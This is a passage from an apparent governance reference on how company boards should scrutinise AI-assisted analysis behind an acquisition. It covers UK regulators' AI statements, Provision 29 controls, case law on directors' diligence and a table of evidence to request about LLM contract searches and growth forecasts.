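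The Bank of England has asked for less. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (January 2026), two of its senior supervisors, Gerken and Wallis, told banks' chief executives to adopt AI without compromising safety and soundness, and to discuss the supervisors' priorities with their boards where relevant. SS1/23 is not a rule, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as an expectation "with enforcement bite". *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* says boards should understand the risks of the most capable models, but it is about cyber-attacks and says it sets no new expectations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, published examples of good and bad AI practice in October and relies on its existing rules, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains.

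The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participating banks thought tracing how inputs become outputs was not tenable for increasingly complex models, and that firms should put more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The banks have an interest in this view, since they would save work if supervisors agreed, but LLM answers really are hard to explain.

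All these statements are mainly about how a financial firm manages its AI systems. A bank could satisfy them and still bring its board a paper based on contracts nobody had read. If the company buying the supplier is a manufacturer, none of the supervisors' statements applies to it.

### Provision 29 and controls over AI-assisted analysis

A listed manufacturer has to deal with Provision 29 of the Financial Reporting Council's UK Corporate Governance Code. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It should also describe how it monitored and reviewed them, any that did not work effectively, and what the company has done or will do about those. Companies with a calendar financial year will publish their first declarations in early 2027.

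A company can legally depart from the provision, but the listing rules require it to report whether it complied and to explain any departure. The Code does not require an outside firm to check the declaration.

Each board decides which of its controls are material. The Financial Reporting Council's guidance on the Code suggests these could include controls over information and technology risks, and names AI as an example of a new technology. Controls over AI-assisted analysis can therefore fall within Provision 29, but using an LLM doesn't automatically make them material.

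A single check on one deal is unlikely to count as a control, because a control is normally a procedure the company repeats. If the company buys a business every few months, a standing rule that lawyers must check a sample of the results from every LLM contract search could well be material. A company that makes one acquisition in ten years would have less reason to treat the rule as material.

The goodwill test is a stronger candidate because it recurs every year and affects the published accounts. In the earlier example, lowering the long-run growth rate from 2% to 1% removed a margin of £29m. If a write-down beyond that point would matter to investors, the review of the growth rate is probably a material control, and the audit committee should know what part an LLM played in proposing the rate. The committee could ask internal audit for proof that the review took place, such as a record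 of the rates management considered and who challenged them.

The declaration itself is of limited use to a director voting on the purchase. It covers the controls on one date, so a company that skipped its checks in March and repaired the procedure by October could still declare in December that the control was effective. The growth forecast can also be wrong even when the control works as designed.

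### Does AI raise the standard of diligence?

Directors' legal duties have developed around people who work part-time and depend on executives for information. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, argues that AI is loosening both limits because directors can now analyse data, test scenarios and look for risks without waiting for management. Regulators, investors and courts may therefore judge directors partly on what they could have found out with the tools available. The article predicts that directors will find it harder to justify overlooking a risk that such a tool could reasonably have identified.

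Marlen Heide works for the World Economic Forum. Helle Bank Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, and founded Competent Boards, which trains directors. Both businesses would benefit if directors believed they were legally expected to use AI. The article's figure that 49% of directors are reviewing which decisions should stay with humans comes from a Board Intelligence survey. These ties don't refute the argument, but the article cites no ruling against a director for failing to use AI, and it phrases its main claims as questions and possibilities.

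The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reaches a similar view based on Australian law. It thinks the "reasonable person" standard will probably change as boards become familiar with AI, and cites a warning that UK lawyers could be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

*ASIC v Bekier* shows how such a change could happen without a new statute. Its test already includes facts that directors would have known by taking ordinary care. If ordinary care comes to include a ten-minute search with an AI tool, the law will treat directors as knowing what that search would have found.

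An American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), supports the argument. A federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but the court did not accept common practice as a complete defence. On that reasoning, directors could not excuse themselves merely because most boards don't use AI yet.

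The radio, though, delivered a forecast that sailors already trusted, while an LLM's answer may be wrong, or may change when the question is repeated. In *Inspired Medical v S Mohindra* (2026), the Supreme Court of Queensland refused to accept ChatGPT's output as evidence of what "medical centre" ordinarily means, noting that the accuracy of its answers is unknown. Courts may be reluctant to blame directors for not consulting a source that the courts themselves would not accept as evidence.

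AI helps directors more with analysis than with finding missing facts. At Star, an executive removed the mention of Suncity from a board paper, and no software could have found it in the finished version.

Hindsight can also make a missed risk look more obvious than it was. Suppose the largest customer leaves and a shareholder's lawyer asks an LLM to list the risks in the old board pack. Losing the customer is on the list, along with 40 others that never materialised. A fairer test would give the tool only what the directors had, ask a question they had reason to ask, and repeat the question many times to see how often and how prominently the risk appears.

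A higher standard of diligence is therefore plausible, but directors should treat it as a prediction. The price depends on the supplier's largest customers staying, which is a better reason for directors to ask about them.

### When directors do the analysis themselves

If directors respond to this pressure with their own analysis, they may take over management's work. Suppose a director spends a weekend with an LLM and forecasts 7% growth. The finance chief then has to defend her 6% forecast against a model she has never seen. If the board adopts 7%, she no longer answers for the number, and the directors have produced the forecast they were supposed to review.

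Directors can avoid this by using AI to find questions and leaving management to answer them with evidence. A director who uses an LLM to find that forecast growth exceeds past growth can ask the finance chief why, without proposing another rate. Most directors use AI only to summarise papers for now, so the risk of a board doing its own separate analysis looks modest.

A more immediate worry is that everyone will consult similar tools. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. The Code already treats groupthink as a threat to good decisions. Mondaq describes the same risk when every director accepts an AI tool's single recommendation.

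A survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the supply of AI was concentrated. The three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector. The survey also doesn't measure how often the suppliers' models make the same mistake.

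Using different AI suppliers may not solve the problem. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), working group members warned that autonomous AI systems can fail together even when the underlying models differ. They were discussing operations at financial firms, but the same applies when management's LLM and six directors' LLMs all read the same board paper. If the paper omits a contract, all seven will miss it. A director who reads the ten largest contracts would add more than a seventh AI summary.

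### The three AI uses in the acquisition paper

**The contract search** deserves the most checking. The price depends on customers staying, the company can't undo the purchase, and the board couldn't tell from the paper if the search had missed a clause. Checking costs little compared with the possible loss. The lawyers have read the ten largest customers' contracts, so the board should ask for the 100 most valuable of the rest to be read before it votes. It should ask for the other 740 to be read only if the search missed several clauses in those 100.

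**The growth forecast** matters at least as much, but more checking would soon stop helping, because future growth can't be proved and an error might take years to show. The board should ask what happens at rates below 6%. The purchase still makes sense at 5%, the supplier's past rate, but not below 4%, which is a narrow margin for a forecast. Directors who find it too narrow should press for a lower price, or for part of the payment to depend on growth, rather than delay the vote for another forecast.

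**The market research** needs less evidence. An analyst has already checked every claim against its source, and anyone who opens the sources can quickly find any errors that remain. The board should concentrate on the claims that support the growth rate or the price, rather than on background such as the industry's history. If six of the 40 claims do, somebody outside the deal team can recheck those six in an afternoon.

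### Questions, evidence and grounds for delay

The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator, court or standard-setter has issued or approved it. It applies to the supplier purchase and similar purchases.

| Question | Evidence to request | Who supplies it | What would justify a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did AI do, including at our advisers? | A statement that names each use and who checked it | The chief financial officer, with written answers from the bank, consultancy and law firm | An adviser won't say whether AI produced something the price depends on |
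| Which contracts has a person read? | A list ranked by revenue, with the clauses the LLM missed | The lawyers who read them | Nobody has read the largest customers' contracts, or a sample found several missed clauses and nobody read further |
| How often does the tool miss a clause? | The number of test contracts with the clause, the misses, the date and the version | The team that ran the test | The board would be relying on the tool alone, and nobody has tested it |
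| Why 6% growth, and what if it is 4%? | Past sales, signed orders, the value at lower rates, and runs of the prompt without the price | The chief financial officer | The price needs faster growth than the evidence supports |
| Do the sources support the claims behind the price? | The relevant passage for each of those claims | The analyst, with a recheck by internal audit | An unsupported claim affects the price, and nobody has recalculated it |
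| Who checked this without a stake in the deal? | A report to the board on what the checker read and found | An outside lawyer or internal audit | Everyone who checked the contracts wants the deal or is paid on completion |
| What can we recover if we are wrong? | The draft conditions and warranties, with their caps and deadlines | The law firm | The largest customer can leave, and nobody has negotiated any protection |

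A director who asks for a delay should name the missing evidence, the person who will supply it and the date it will arrive. For example, the director could ask for the lawyers to read the next 100 contracts by Thursday, which management can do and the seller can probably accept. A vaguer request, such as "We need more comfort on the AI", could keep a deal team busy for a month without producing anything the board can use.

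Most decisions need far less evidence than this. For the price trial in one region, a director could ask what AI did in the analysis, who is responsible for the analysis, and what result would make the company stop the trial.
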